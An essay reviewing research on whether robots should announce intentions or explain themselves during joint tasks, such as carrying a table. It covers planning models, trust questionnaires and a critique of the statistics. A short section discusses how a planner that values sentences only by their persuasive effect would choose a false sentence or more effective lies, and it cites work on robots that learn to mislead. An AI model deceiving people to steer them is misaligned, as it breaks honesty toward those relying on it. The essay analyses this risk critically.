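# Whether robots should state their intentions aloud, and whether people believe their explanations

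## What a robot can say and what would make it true

Human-robot collaboration is work that a person and a robot do together, such as assembling a product, passing tools or moving furniture. The person can't see the robot's plan, so the robot's designers have to decide how much of it to reveal and how. The obvious way is speech. A robot can tell people what to do, announce what it is about to do, or explain why it is doing it. Researchers have tested both whether such talk helps the work and whether people believe it. These are different questions, because a person can follow a robot without believing what it says.

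*Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a person and a robot carrying a table out of a room. They can turn the table so that the robot faces either the door or back into the room. The robot's sensors point forward, so they detect the exit properly only if the robot faces the door. The person doesn't know that, and the table is already at a slight angle that makes the other turn look shorter. So the person tries to turn the table counterclockwise, the robot tries to turn it clockwise, and it doesn't move.

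The robot could keep pushing and let the person infer from the resistance that it has a different plan. It could give way. It could also say "Let's rotate the table clockwise," "I'm going to turn clockwise," or "I need to be able to see the door with my forward-facing camera."

### Commands, intention statements and explanations

In a *command*, the robot asks a person to take a specific action, and a polite request counts. In an *intention statement*, the robot says what it is about to do. In a *state-conveying explanation*, the robot gives a reason for its behavior by saying what it knows, needs or is aiming at. Nikolaidis and colleagues call this last kind a "state-conveying action". Their two examples are the camera sentence and "I think I know the best way of doing the task," which gives a reason of sorts but tells the listener much less.

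Real sentences don't always fit one type. Nikolaidis and colleagues classify "Let's rotate the table clockwise" as a command. Elsewhere in the same paper, they treat a nearly identical sentence as the robot declaring the action it wants to take, which makes people less likely to attribute its movement to a malfunction. Both descriptions are right because the robot and the person are holding opposite ends of the table and must turn it together. By saying "let's", the robot asks the person to do their part and announces that it will do its own. In the philosophy of language, Hancher's *The classification of cooperative illocutionary acts* (1979, online 2008) compared five standard classifications of what speakers do with sentences and found that all five neglect acts that both direct the hearer and commit the speaker, such as offering and inviting.

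If a robot says "let's rotate clockwise" and a person then rotates clockwise, the person may have done as the robot asked, or may have only then learned which way the robot was going and stopped fighting it. An experiment that uses only "let's" can't separate these explanations, but comparing "you turn it clockwise" with "I'm turning it clockwise" would separate them.

Robots' statements can also be sorted by what they reveal about the robot. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an agent's current state, the reasoning behind its actions, and its future plans. Intention statements reveal plans. State-conveying explanations can reveal state or reasoning, depending on the sentence. A bare command needn't reveal any of them, which may be why it appeals when there is a heavy table to move.

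### What speech is for, and what it costs

People who do something together rely on *common ground*, which Clark (2025), in *Common Ground*, defines as the knowledge, beliefs, perceptions and assumptions that they believe they share. The belief that these are shared is important. Suppose the person at the table decides to give in and turn clockwise, and the robot's planner settles on giving in too, but neither tells the other. They both switch, and the table is stuck again. Each had a decent guess about what the other wanted, but they lacked a plan that each could count on the other having. One sentence said aloud can supply that plan.

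Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) argue in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* that joint activity depends on partners being able to predict each other, and that common ground lets them do so. Among humans, speech often makes this prediction possible before anyone moves. When two people assemble furniture, according to *Psychological research on joint action*, they talk to settle in advance who will do what.

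A robot and a stranger start with very little common ground. Clark points out that chatbots have no biography to share and belong to no profession or hometown, so people talk to artificial agents on the pretense that these are real agents of a nonstandard type. Thellman and de Graaf's *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* describes a further difficulty with robots, which perceive the world differently from people in ways that people may not readily grasp. A human walking backward with a table can glance over a shoulder at the door, and a person working with this robot has no way to tell from the situation that it can't do the equivalent. The camera sentence gives the person that fact, which a command would not.

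But talking takes effort. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, list eleven costs of getting a message across. The speaker has to formulate and produce the utterance, the listener has to hear and understand it, and they share the rest, including the costs of delays, of mistakes and of repairing the mistakes. They claim that people try to minimize the total work both parties do until they agree that the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand.

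If a programmer wrote the sentences beforehand, as in the table task, speaking takes the robot almost no effort, but the listener still has to attend to each sentence while holding up one end of a table. A designer who considers only the robot's effort will make it talk too much. The listener may also misunderstand, because "turn left" means opposite things to two parties facing each other across a tabletop. A human partner who was asked "whose left?" would clear this up in a second, but a robot that can only play fixed sentences leaves the person to work out what it meant.

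A robot could convey some of its intentions silently. It could start its turn early and visibly. Sebanz and Knoblich (2009) review evidence that people use their own motor system to predict what others are about to do, which is more direct than words and, by implication, faster. Most of that evidence comes from people watching people, so it is less clear how well it applies to a machine built unlike a human body. The robot could also show a light on the side it means to move toward, or turn its head and cameras to the door so that the person can follow its gaze. Li and colleagues note that lights and gestures are spatially precise but easy to miss in a cluttered space, while speech works despite clutter but can be drowned out by noise or annoy people. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that a team may do well to talk at the start and switch to something less demanding, such as the feel of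 the table, once both sides share an understanding of the task. That seems sensible for announcing a direction, but it's much harder to see how a push or a blinking light could convey a fact about a camera.

### Accurate, kept, faithful

What would make a robot's sentence true depends on the kind of sentence it is. Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes, so that they leave the store with identical lists. If the detective wrote "bacon" when the man bought pork chops, he can fix the error by changing the word. If the shopper's own list says "bacon" and he bought pork chops, changing the word doesn't fix his error, because the list was meant to guide what he bought. Statements and explanations are like the detective's list, because the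 words have to match the world. With promises and commands, somebody has to make the world match the words.

A robot's statements therefore face different tests:

- A statement is *accurate* if it matches the facts about the world or the robot's abilities.
- An intention statement or promise is *kept* if the robot then carries it out.
- A stated reason is *faithful* if it reflects the process that actually produced the action.

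Pure commands face none of them. "Turn the table clockwise" isn't true or false, though it may be bad advice.

Whether a robot does what it said depends partly on what happens after it speaks. Nikolaidis and colleagues designed their planner so that the robot gives way to a person who won't budge. If such a robot had said "I'm going to turn clockwise," the statement could have matched its plan at that moment, and the robot could still have given way a few seconds later.

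In Searle's account, a person who gives an explanation expresses a belief, and is insincere if they don't hold it. Whether a robot has beliefs in this sense is debatable. But some process selected the robot's action, so we can judge whether its explanation is faithful by asking whether the stated reason plays any part in that process. This is a question about software, and it can be answered at least sometimes.

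The camera sentence is accurate, but it fails the test of faithfulness, or at best half passes it. It correctly describes what the robot can see from where, though "need" overstates things a little, since the model assumes that the robot can finish the job facing the wrong way. The planner chose the robot's action using a reward of 20 for leaving with the robot facing the door and 15 for leaving the other way around, and it cut the value of any reward by a tenth for each step taken to get there. Three extra steps of deadlock reduce the 20 to about 14.6, which is worse than taking the 15 at once. The planner weighed those numbers against its running estimate of how willing the person was to switch. Seeing the door was not among the quantities it compared. The researchers wrote the camera sentence by hand and attached it. One could fairly reply that the door-facing position got its 20 because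 of the camera, but then the sentence reports the designers' reason for the number and not the computation that moved the robot.

*Judged truthfulness* is how far the listener believes the statement, whether or not it is true. The person across the table cannot see through the robot's camera or inspect its planner. Nikolaidis and colleagues observe that people in this task cannot verify the robot's "why". Listeners may therefore disbelieve an accurate statement or believe a false one, and some participants in the study did doubt what the robot said.

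### How listeners decide what to believe

People don't believe everything they understand. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans have a set of mental mechanisms, which they call *epistemic vigilance*, for guarding against misinformation from others. They distinguish this vigilance from distrust by comparing it to walking down a crowded street, where people trust one another not to collide but still pay some attention to where others are going.

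Some psychologists have argued that people are more gullible than this, accepting whatever they hear and examining it afterward, if at all. Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues gave participants made-up facts about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal marking it true or false. Participants distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues aren't persuaded, because it made no difference to participants what a Monishna is. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran a similar experiment with statements whose falsity would matter to a listener, such as "Patrick is a good father," the automatic acceptance disappeared. A robot's remark about which way to turn a table presumably matters to the person holding the table.

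Vigilant listeners assess both the source of a message and its content. They consider whether the speaker is competent on the topic and means to share what it knows, and whether the message fits what they already believe. The person at the table believes that counterclockwise is shorter. "I think I know the best way" contradicts that belief and offers only the robot's authority against it, so whether the person accepts it depends on whether they trust the robot. "I need to see the door" gives a reason the person can check against what they already know. Cameras point in a particular direction and doors matter when leaving a room, so the conclusion more or less follows. Sperber and colleagues think the purpose of arguments is to persuade listeners who won't take the speaker's word for it.

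They also note that a speaker has little to gain from misleading a partner in joint action. Even so, the person seems to have reason to worry about more than the robot's competence. Thellman and de Graaf point out that explanations also serve to influence what the audience thinks of the explainer. A company that sells robots has an interest in what customers think of its robots, even when robot and customer are working toward the same goal, such as moving a table out of a room.

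People exercise vigilance differently with commands than with assertions. According to Sperber and colleagues, someone who asserts something claims enough authority to be believed, while someone who makes a request claims enough practical or moral authority for the hearer to comply. A person can accept the robot's right to direct the turn without forming an opinion about its reasons.

### Measuring trust

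Researchers mostly measure trust in robots with questionnaires. Malle and Ullman, whose definition appears in the HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust – version 2* (2024), say that one party trusts another when it accepts vulnerability because it expects the other's future actions to have certain qualities. These qualities fall into two groups, which are close to the two things a vigilant listener checks in a source. *Performance trust* is trust that the robot is competent and reliable, and *moral trust* is trust that it is sincere, ethical and well-meaning.

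In the *MDMT* questionnaire (Ullman and Malle, 2019), people rate how well each of 16 words or short phrases describes the robot, from 0 ("not at all") to 7 ("very"). Eight items, including "competent" and "predictable", measure performance trust, and the other eight, including "sincere" and "has integrity", measure moral trust. (The 2019 version uses the term "capacity trust", while the HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) lists the same items under "performance trust".) Each score is the average of its eight ratings. People who think a word such as "candid" can't sensibly describe a machine can tick "Does Not Fit", which researchers treat as a missing answer. A moral trust score therefore reflects only people who thought the question made sense.

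*Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* (Ullman and Malle, 2019) tested this split with 798 people across 32 conditions, in which a robot's behavior became more or less reliable, capable, ethical or sincere. Ratings changed in the expected directions, but the pattern fitted two kinds of trust better than four, with reliable and capable in one and ethical and sincere in the other. The moral kind is less settled. Version 2 of the questionnaire adds benevolence, with items such as "kind". A rival scale, *Mortal vs. Machine*, omits benevolence; its stated reasons are that current robots cannot show genuine goodwill and that many people drop out when faced with such items.

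Many experiments use a much simpler measure. In the table-carrying study, participants rated their agreement with "The robot is trustworthy" from 1 to 5. A 3 could come from someone who found the robot skilled but evasive, or from someone who found it honest but clumsy. The rating also doesn't measure whether participants thought the robot was telling the truth, since a person can trust a robot overall and still not believe a particular statement it makes.

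## Planning models that decide when a robot should speak

A robot moving a table with a person has to choose between pushing and speaking without knowing how the person will react. Nikolaidis and colleagues built a planner that estimates how much the team would gain from each action and chooses the one with the higher estimate. The estimates do not depend on whether what the robot says is true.

### Planning around a person the robot can't read

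Planners of this kind build on the *Markov decision process*, which describes a situation that changes in steps. It consists of the possible states, the available actions, the chance that each action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. Solving it means finding a policy, a rule that gives the best action in every state. In a *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP), the robot can't see part of the state. It assigns a probability to each possibility for the hidden part and revises these probabilities as evidence comes in. Its policy gives the best action for each set of probabilities. Doctors face a similar problem when they decide whether to treat a patient now or order another test, since the test takes time and helps only by changing how likely each diagnosis seems.

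At the table, the robot can see how far the table has turned and which way the person has been pushing. It can't see how stubborn the person is. The team earns one shared reward, and the robot tries to maximize the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(t)$$

where $R(t)$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, 0.9 here, which takes a tenth off for each step of delay.

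The person in this model follows a *mode* (turning the table one way or the other) rather than calculating what to do, and judges the robot's mode only from the last few steps. If the two push in opposite directions, the person switches to the robot's mode at the next step with probability $\alpha$, their *adaptability*, which ranges from 0 for someone who never gives way to pushing to 1 for someone who gives way after one push. If the robot has just given a command instead, they switch with probability $c$, their *compliance*. Nikolaidis and colleagues use separate numbers because people may respond differently to a command than to a push.

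After each response, the robot updates its probability for every combination of $\alpha$ and $c$. In simplified form:

$$b'(\alpha, c) = \eta \, P(\text{response} \mid \alpha, c) \, b(\alpha, c)$$

Here $b$ is the old probability, $b'$ is the new one, and $\eta$ rescales the results to add up to 1. $c$ and $\alpha$ can each be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, which makes 25 combinations, and the researchers took the starting probabilities from an online study of the same task. If the person refuses a command, the robot multiplies each combination's probability by $1 - c$, which rules out $c = 1$. If the person refuses a push, the robot multiplies by $1 - \alpha$ instead, and its estimate of $c$ doesn't change. In real people the two are probably related, and someone who refuses two pushes may also be less willing to follow commands.

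In the paper's simulations, one simulated person with $\alpha = 0$ and $c = 1$ resists the robot's pushes but turns the table when the robot gives a command. Another, with 0 for both, ignores pushes and commands alike, so the robot gives way. The robot pushes before it talks in these runs, which makes sense because a push also turns the table if the person happens to agree, while a command uses up a step even if the person didn't need it.

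In Nikolaidis and colleagues' model, the robot gives way because the discount makes later rewards worth less. Without the discount, it would hold out against anyone it expected to give in eventually. They describe the robot as giving way to retain the person's trust, but trust doesn't appear in the reward.

### Commands test people and explanations change them

A command may get the table turned, and if it doesn't, the refusal tells the robot something about $c$. A state-conveying explanation works differently in the model, because it changes the person. The researchers describe its effect with a table of probabilities, $T_\alpha(\alpha, a, \alpha')$, which gives the chance that someone with adaptability $\alpha$ has adaptability $\alpha'$ after hearing explanation $a$. Leaving compliance aside, the update becomes

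$$b'(\alpha') = \eta \sum_{\alpha} T_\alpha(\alpha, a, \alpha') \, P(\text{response} \mid \alpha) \, b(\alpha)$$

The robot should explain itself if it has found the person stubborn, in the hope that its next push will work better, and just push if the person seems flexible. In the full equations, an explanation can raise compliance in the same way, but Nikolaidis and colleagues estimated only the effect on adaptability and left compliance for future work.

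The model also assumes that an explanation doesn't reveal which way the robot wants to turn. That is true of "I think I know the best way of doing the task," but anyone who hears the camera sentence and can see the door will know which way to turn. The robot never chooses between a command and an explanation, because the researchers built one planner that can push or command and another that can push or explain.

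### When a command is worth the time

A simplified example, which isn't in the paper but uses its rewards and discount, shows how the choice works. Suppose the robot and the person have just pushed against each other, and the robot can now either yield or give a command. Yielding earns 15 at once. A command takes one step, after which the person either complies, for 20, or refuses, in which case the robot yields for 15. Commanding once is therefore worth

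$$0.9 \times [20c + 15(1 - c)] = 0.9 \times (15 + 5c)$$

This is more than 15 only if $c$ is greater than 1/3.

The robot doesn't know $c$, so it uses an estimate. Suppose it starts out thinking $c$ is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.75. A person with $c = 0.25$ is three times as likely to refuse as a person with $c = 0.75$, so each refusal triples the odds that $c = 0.25$.

| Refusals so far | Probability that c = 0.75 | Expected c | Value of one more command, then yielding | Value of yielding now |
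|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 15.75 | 15 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 15.19 | 15 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.300 | 14.85 | 15 |

The robot commands twice and then yields. This plan is worth about 15.83 at the start, only slightly more than the 15 for yielding in silence, and the option of a second command adds less than a tenth of a point.

The same arithmetic applies to pushing again, with $\alpha$ in place of $c$. An explanation may have to do better than either. If the robot spends one step explaining and another pushing, the discount applies twice, and the explanation pays only if it raises $\alpha$ above about 0.70. (If the person remembers the earlier push and gives way as soon as they hear the reason, the threshold drops back to 1/3.)

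All these thresholds depend on the assumption that saying a sentence takes a full step. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (2026) tests AI agents both when speaking uses up steps and when they can send messages while acting, without using extra steps. A robot that can say "let's rotate clockwise" while it pushes clockwise loses no time by speaking. The only reason for it to stay silent would then be the burden on the listener, which the table model doesn't include.

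### Choosing what to say from what the listener has in mind

The table-carrying robot has its sentences ready and only decides when to use them. Other planners also choose the content.

*Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Unhelkar, Li and Shah, 2020) presents CommPlan, a planner for a kitchen in which a person makes sandwiches and a robot arm fills cups with juice. They can't both work at the same spot, and the robot can't directly observe where the person means to go next. It can announce its own destination, ask "Where are you going?", or ask the person to make the next sandwich at a particular place, and it compares these options with moving silently.

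CommPlan charges for speech according to how recently the robot last spoke:

$$\text{cost} = \rho_a \exp\left[\left(1 - \frac{t}{h}\right) \log \rho_b\right]$$

With the values used in the kitchen ($\rho_a = 1$, $\rho_b = 15$ and $h = 3$ seconds), the penalty for a second message is 15 points right after the first, about 4 after a second and a half, and 1 from three seconds on. The planner also rewards the robot for going to a destination it has announced and penalizes it for not going. Unlike the table-carrying robot, this robot therefore has an incentive to do what it said it would.

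CommPlan models a person's answers differently from the robot's own statements. When the robot asks a question, the model assumes a 0.9 chance that the person answers and a 0.9 chance that the answer is true as the robot receives it, mostly because speech recognition makes mistakes. When the robot says "I am going to location 3," the model assumes the person avoids location 3 with a fixed probability that the developers set by hand. That single probability has to cover whether the person heard the robot, believed it and cared.

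In a test with 15 people, the team averaged a score of −236 with CommPlan, −292 with a silent robot and −312 with a robot that spoke according to hand-written rules. (Scores are negative because the team loses points every second.) CommPlan did significantly better than both. The rule-based robot spoke about once less per task than CommPlan's and still did slightly worse on average than the silent one, which is decent evidence that talking doesn't automatically help. The comparison is a little unfair to the rule-based robot, though, because it planned its movements as if it couldn't speak, so it couldn't take into account what it had just told the person. Participants' ratings of the robots didn't differ significantly.

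*Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks* (2022) presents a planner that takes into account what the person believes about the world. In one example, a person and a robot are cooking pasta. While the person is in another room, the robot salts the water and turns on the stove. The person returns and sees that the stove is on, but can't see the salt in the water. They may only add the pasta once the water is salted, so they wait for the robot to salt it, and the robot has nothing left to do. To predict this deadlock, the planner keeps a separate record of the person's beliefs and updates it with whatever they would see from where they are.

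A difference between this record and the facts is a *belief divergence*. The robot speaks only if the divergence is relevant, meaning it changes what the person could do next or what an action would achieve. The planner then searches for the smallest set of facts that would fix the problem, trying single facts before pairs. Here the robot would mention the salt but not the stove.

The test simulated two tasks, each from 512 starting situations, and in 87.5% of these the person and the robot began with different beliefs. The older planner, which doesn't account for these differences while planning, succeeded about 22% of the time. The new one always found a workable plan, and about 62% of its plans included speech. But the simulated people believed everything they heard, and the planner is built on the assumption that the robot is never wrong about the world. The robot also speaks about every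 relevant difference in belief, without checking whether the mistake would do the team much harm.

Ying, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *GOMA*, put a number on how much a message matters. Their robot predicts what the person will do now and what they would do if they knew a particular fact, and measures how far apart the two predictions are:

$$\text{value of sharing} = \text{KL}(\text{plan after hearing it} \,\|\, \text{plan before}) - C$$

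KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions, and $C$ is the penalty for speaking. Silence scores 0, so the robot speaks only if the fact would change the person's plan by more than $C$. For example, it wouldn't tell someone on their way to bed about salt. But the measure counts only the size of the change, so a change for the worse scores as well as an equally large change for the better. As a safeguard, the robot shares only facts it is confident about, though it can be confident and wrong. When it shares a fact, the model replaces the person's belief with the robot's.

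### Saying the informative part first

In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, a 2022 conference paper that appeared online in 2025, Persiani and Hellström (2025) propose that a robot describing its plan begin with whatever best distinguishes that plan from the others the listener might have in mind. If someone in a warehouse asks a robot what it's doing, the robot could list its steps in order, beginning with "I will navigate to the central corridor." That would tell the listener very little, since almost any job in the building would start that way.

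Their robot keeps a model of the listener, which gives a probability to each plan and goal the robot might have. The gap between robot and listener is the negative logarithm of the probability that the listener gives to the truth, so it is zero when the listener is certain of the real plan. To choose a message of $N$ steps, the algorithm

1. lists every combination of $N$ steps from the robot's plan,
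2. works out how far each combination would shrink the gap (its *information gain*),
3. picks the combination with the largest gain and has the robot say those steps in the order it will perform them.

If a listener thinks four plans are equally likely, announcing a step that belongs only to the real plan gives the listener two bits of information, the maximum, while announcing a step common to all four gives none. The search for the best steps to announce is simple, but it takes much more computation as the number of combinations grows. A ten-step plan has 45 possible pairs of steps, while a 36-step plan has almost 377,000 combinations of five.

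Ten participants worked through 12 warehouse scenarios on a screen, reading the robot's plan one step at a time and guessing its goal from three options. When the robot gave the most informative steps first ("I will grab a red circle"), 85% of their guesses were right after a fifth of the plan, or about two of its nine steps. They needed half the plan to do as well when the robot gave it backward, and nearly all of it when the robot gave it in order. The study was small, but the differences were large and statistically significant. On standard planning problems without human participants, the backward order was as informative as the most-informative-first order for roughly the first tenth of the plan. A designer who doesn't want to model the listener could get a good part of the benefit by having the robot state its goal first.

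This method also keeps the robot from announcing a step that isn't in its plan. Such a step gets a score of minus infinity, because a listener who believed it would rule out the real plan. What the robot says about its plan is therefore accurate when it speaks, but the method doesn't make it stick to the plan afterward. The method also assumes that listeners know exactly how the robot plans and believe each step it announces, but a stranger in a corridor may do neither.

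### What it would take to model belief

In the table model, a sentence is worth whatever it does to $\alpha$ or $c$. Suppose the designers gave the robot one true sentence and one false one, and the false one raised adaptability more. The robot would use the false one. It would be lying to get the table out of the room the better way, since it shares the team's reward, but nothing in the calculation would count against the lie. (Where a robot's goals differ from the person's, *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019) finds that misleading behavior can emerge without anyone designing it.)

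The planner also doesn't model disbelief. A person who hears "I think I know the best way" and doesn't believe it may turn the table anyway, because arguing while holding a table is tiring. The planner doesn't distinguish this person from someone the robot convinced. If someone catches the robot saying something false, the planner's estimate of how well the robot's next explanation will work doesn't change.

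Some planners include trust. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) treats the person's trust as a hidden variable that the robot estimates and can try to change, and *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) updates trust from the robot's task successes and failures. Trust in this sense is closer to trust in the robot's performance than to belief in what it says.

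Adding belief to the table model would take at least three new parts. The planner would need the probability that the person gives to the claim itself, a number for how much weight they put on the robot's word, and a rule for how their belief affects which way they push. Jian (2026), in *Where Do You Mean?*, offers a formula for the first two in a design for teams of robots that talk to one another, though the full experiments are still to come. It treats a message as testimony that might be wrong. Without a correction for repeated evidence, the update is

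$$b'(x) \propto b(x)\,[\kappa L(x) + (1 - \kappa) U(x)]$$

where $L$ is how well the message fits each possibility $x$, $U$ is a background distribution that ignores the message, and $\kappa$ is the sender's reliability. Suppose a person at the table thinks there's a 20% chance that the robot really needs to face the door, and the robot says that it does. If $U$ is even between the two possibilities and the person gives the robot a $\kappa$ of 0.9, their belief rises to about 83%. With a $\kappa$ of 0.3 it reaches only about 32%, and with a $\kappa$ of 0 it doesn't move.

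Reliability can also vary from sentence to sentence. In the listener model in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), a listener considers how likely the speaker would be to say something if it were true and if it were false. A person might reasonably think that a robot would say "I know the best way" in either case because someone programmed it to, so hearing the sentence shouldn't change their belief. They may think it less likely that anyone would program a robot to mention a forward-facing camera that it doesn't need.

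A belief variable wouldn't make the robot honest, because a planner that can predict which false statements people will believe can choose more effective lies. The designers would also have to forbid or penalize statements that are likely to be false given the robot's information. In the table task, the designers wrote the robot's sentences, so they were responsible for checking them. A robot that composes its own sentences would need some way to check them against the information it has.

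The robot would also have to tell disbelief from stubbornness, which it can't do by watching a person turn the table once. Someone who refuses after hearing about the camera may think the robot is wrong, or may believe it and not care, and someone who complies may be convinced or merely fed up. It would help to ask them, or to test them in a second room where the robot has to turn counterclockwise to face the door. Someone who believed the explanation would now turn the table counterclockwise without being told, while someone who had only learned to comply would probably try clockwise again.

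## The table-carrying experiments

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested their planner online. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short computer jobs for pay, and showed them videos of HERB, a mobile robot with arms. Each participant picked one of two ways to get the table out of the room, then clicked a button to turn the table clockwise or counterclockwise. If the robot had chosen the same direction, a video showed the table turning. If not, the table stayed where it was and the participant saw which way the robot had tried to turn it. This continued until both chose the same direction, and everyone did the whole task twice.

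The researchers wanted disagreement, so they told participants about the slight angle that made the worse way look shorter. They counted it as worse because the robot couldn't see the door and might bump into something. In the experiment, though, the table got out either way. No participant saw the robot miss a door, so their only evidence about which way was better was what the robot said and what they could work out for themselves.

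Giving way also took participants almost no effort. They only had to click the other button, whereas someone holding a real table would feel the robot pull and have to shift their feet. People who earn 50 cents for a job also have a reason to finish it quickly. The results are therefore more useful for comparing the robot's sentences than for predicting how many people would follow a robot while carrying a real table.

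### The studies behind the planner's estimates

Nikolaidis and colleagues ran a study with two groups to get the planner's starting estimates of how readily people switch direction. In both groups, the table didn't move when the participant chose the worse direction. One group then saw a message that the robot had tried to turn the table the other way, while the other group heard the robot ask them to turn it the other way. The researchers scored each person's adaptability as the number of times they switched to the robot's direction divided by the number of clashes, so someone who gave way after the fourth clash scored 0.25. They scored compliance the same way, using commands instead of clashes. Most people who got a command switched at once, and people were generally quicker to follow a command than to give way after a silent clash.

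The robot in this study never gave way, so participants had to switch eventually if they wanted to finish. Their scores therefore measure how long they held out against such a robot, but the planner used those scores to predict how people would treat one that yields. This may not matter much, since participants in the main experiment couldn't know at first that the robot would yield.

A second study measured how an explanation affects adaptability. Participants did one round with a silent robot that could give way. In the next round, the robot began by saying that it knew the best way of doing the task, then aimed for whichever goal the team had not reached in the first round. Adaptability rose sharply between the rounds (F(1, 39) = 45.59, p < 0.001). Most participants became fully adaptable, though some who had been stubborn stayed that way.

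But everyone heard the sentence in the second round, so its effect can't be separated from anything else that changed between the rounds. People may have got used to the task, or tired of arguing. Nikolaidis (2017) reports an experiment that partly tests this in his doctoral thesis, *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*. Forty-three people worked with a silent robot in both halves of a session, and the share who followed it went from 47% to 53%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Only 13% of those who didn't follow it in the first half did so in the second. Repetition alone doesn't seem to make people much more flexible.

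The check is only partial because the robot in the thesis experiment had the same goal in both rounds, while the robot in the explanation study changed its goal. If someone in the explanation study wanted to turn the table counterclockwise but gave way in the first round, the robot would have pushed for counterclockwise in the second. Giving way again would then have been easy with or without a sentence from the robot. The robot would also have told this person that it knew the best way while turning the table the worse way, a statement that was inaccurate by the researchers' own standard.

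The planner's estimate of an explanation's effect comes from this study. The main experiment doesn't have the same weakness, because a different group of people heard each kind of speech.

### How many people gave way

For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 200 people. They excluded those who preferred the robot's way from the start, and so had nothing to change, and anyone who failed an attention check or left incomplete data. That left 151 people, 60% of them women, with an average age of 35.

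The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three robots, all of which could push and could give way. One robot never spoke. Another could also give a command, "Let's rotate the table clockwise," and the third could give a vague explanation, "I think I know the best way of doing the task." In the silent group, 60% of participants switched to the robot's way, compared with 79% in the explanation group and 100% in the command group.

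The published statistics imply that these were 31 of 51 people, 42 of 53 people and all 47 people. The command did significantly better than either silence (p < 0.001) or the vague explanation (p = 0.003). The difference between the explanation and silence wasn't significant, and the researchers concluded that the explanation didn't have the command's positive effect.

Dismissing the explanation seems too harsh, because an improvement of 18 percentage points over silence is still weak evidence that it helped. On the implied counts, the p-value for that comparison is about 0.04 before the researchers' Bonferroni correction and about 0.12 after it. The correction guards against flukes by multiplying each p-value by the number of comparisons. The higher p-value is not evidence that the explanation did nothing.

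The percentages for every group also include people who gave way after the first clash and so never heard the robot speak. If, for example, half of each group gave way then, further silent pushing would have won over only about a fifth of the remaining people, the vague explanation nearly three fifths, and the command all of them. The robot's sentences probably affected the people who heard them more than the group percentages suggest.

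However, the experiment compared whole planners, not just what the robots said. A robot that can speak has one more thing to try before it yields, so people in the speaking groups could get an extra chance to switch. Some of them might have switched after one more silent push. A cleaner test would fix the number of clashes in advance and have the robot speak, or stay silent, at the same moment for everyone.

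The 100% figure is also a little uncertain. Even if 6% of people would refuse the command, about one in twenty samples of 47 people would contain no refusers.

### What the trust ratings can show

Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness from 1 to 5 after each round. Nikolaidis and colleagues expected the ratings to be about the same in all three groups and checked this with equivalence tests, a method from clinical trials.

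In an ordinary test, researchers assume that two groups don't differ and look for evidence that they do. If they find none, the groups may really be alike, or the study may have been too small to detect a difference. In an equivalence test, researchers instead assume that the groups differ by at least a margin they choose, here half a point. If the data rule out a difference that large in either direction, the groups count as equivalent.

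The command group and the silent group passed this test. The explanation group and the silent group did not, so the researchers concluded that the explanation "did not retain human trust," and they later refer to "the loss of trust." But failing an equivalence test doesn't show that trust was lost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the explanation group's average was 0.2 points lower than the silent group's, and that the data were compatible with anything from 0.6 lower to 0.2 higher. The groups would fail the test because 0.6 is more than half a point, yet there might be no difference between them. To show a loss of trust, the researchers would have needed a significant result from an ordinary test, and they don't report one.

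The ratings probably also depend on whether people got their way. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) presented the silent planner as a way to guide people while maintaining their trust. Nikolaidis's thesis describes experiments with this planner in which people rated a robot that could yield as more trustworthy than one that never did (p = 0.048), and people who refused to follow the robot trusted it more after it gave in (p < 0.001). In the main speech experiment, about 40% of the silent group got their way, compared with nobody in the command group. The command group's ratings still held up, which counts in the command's favor.

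### A bolder claim and a concrete reason

The researchers suspected that "I think I know" made the robot sound unsure. They recruited another 52 people for a robot that said "I know the best way of doing the task," and 90% of them switched. For another 52 people, the robot gave a reason, explaining that its forward-facing camera had to have a view of the door, and 94% switched. The researchers compared each new group with the 53 people from the main experiment who had the "I think I know" robot.

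| What the robot could say | People who switched (implied counts) | Reported share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31 of 51 | 60% |
| "I think I know the best way of doing the task" | 42 of 53 | 79% |
| "I know the best way of doing the task" | 47 of 52 | 90% |
| "I need to be able to see the door with my forward-facing camera" | 49 of 52 | 94% |
| "Let's rotate the table clockwise" | 47 of 47 | 100% |

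The difference between 79% and 90% wasn't significant, and trust ratings in those two groups were similar. The difference between 79% and 94% was significant (p = 0.024). Trust also appeared higher with the camera sentence, but that difference wasn't significant (p = 0.095), which the researchers attributed to the small sample.

This is thin evidence that people want a real reason and not a boast. The camera sentence persuaded two more people than "I know the best way," and the researchers never compared those groups directly. They also didn't correct the p-value of 0.024. Doubling it to allow for the two follow-up comparisons would give 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The 15-point gap between the vague explanation and the camera sentence counts as a finding, while the larger gap between silence and the vague explanation doesn't, mostly because the researchers corrected one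 p-value and not the other.

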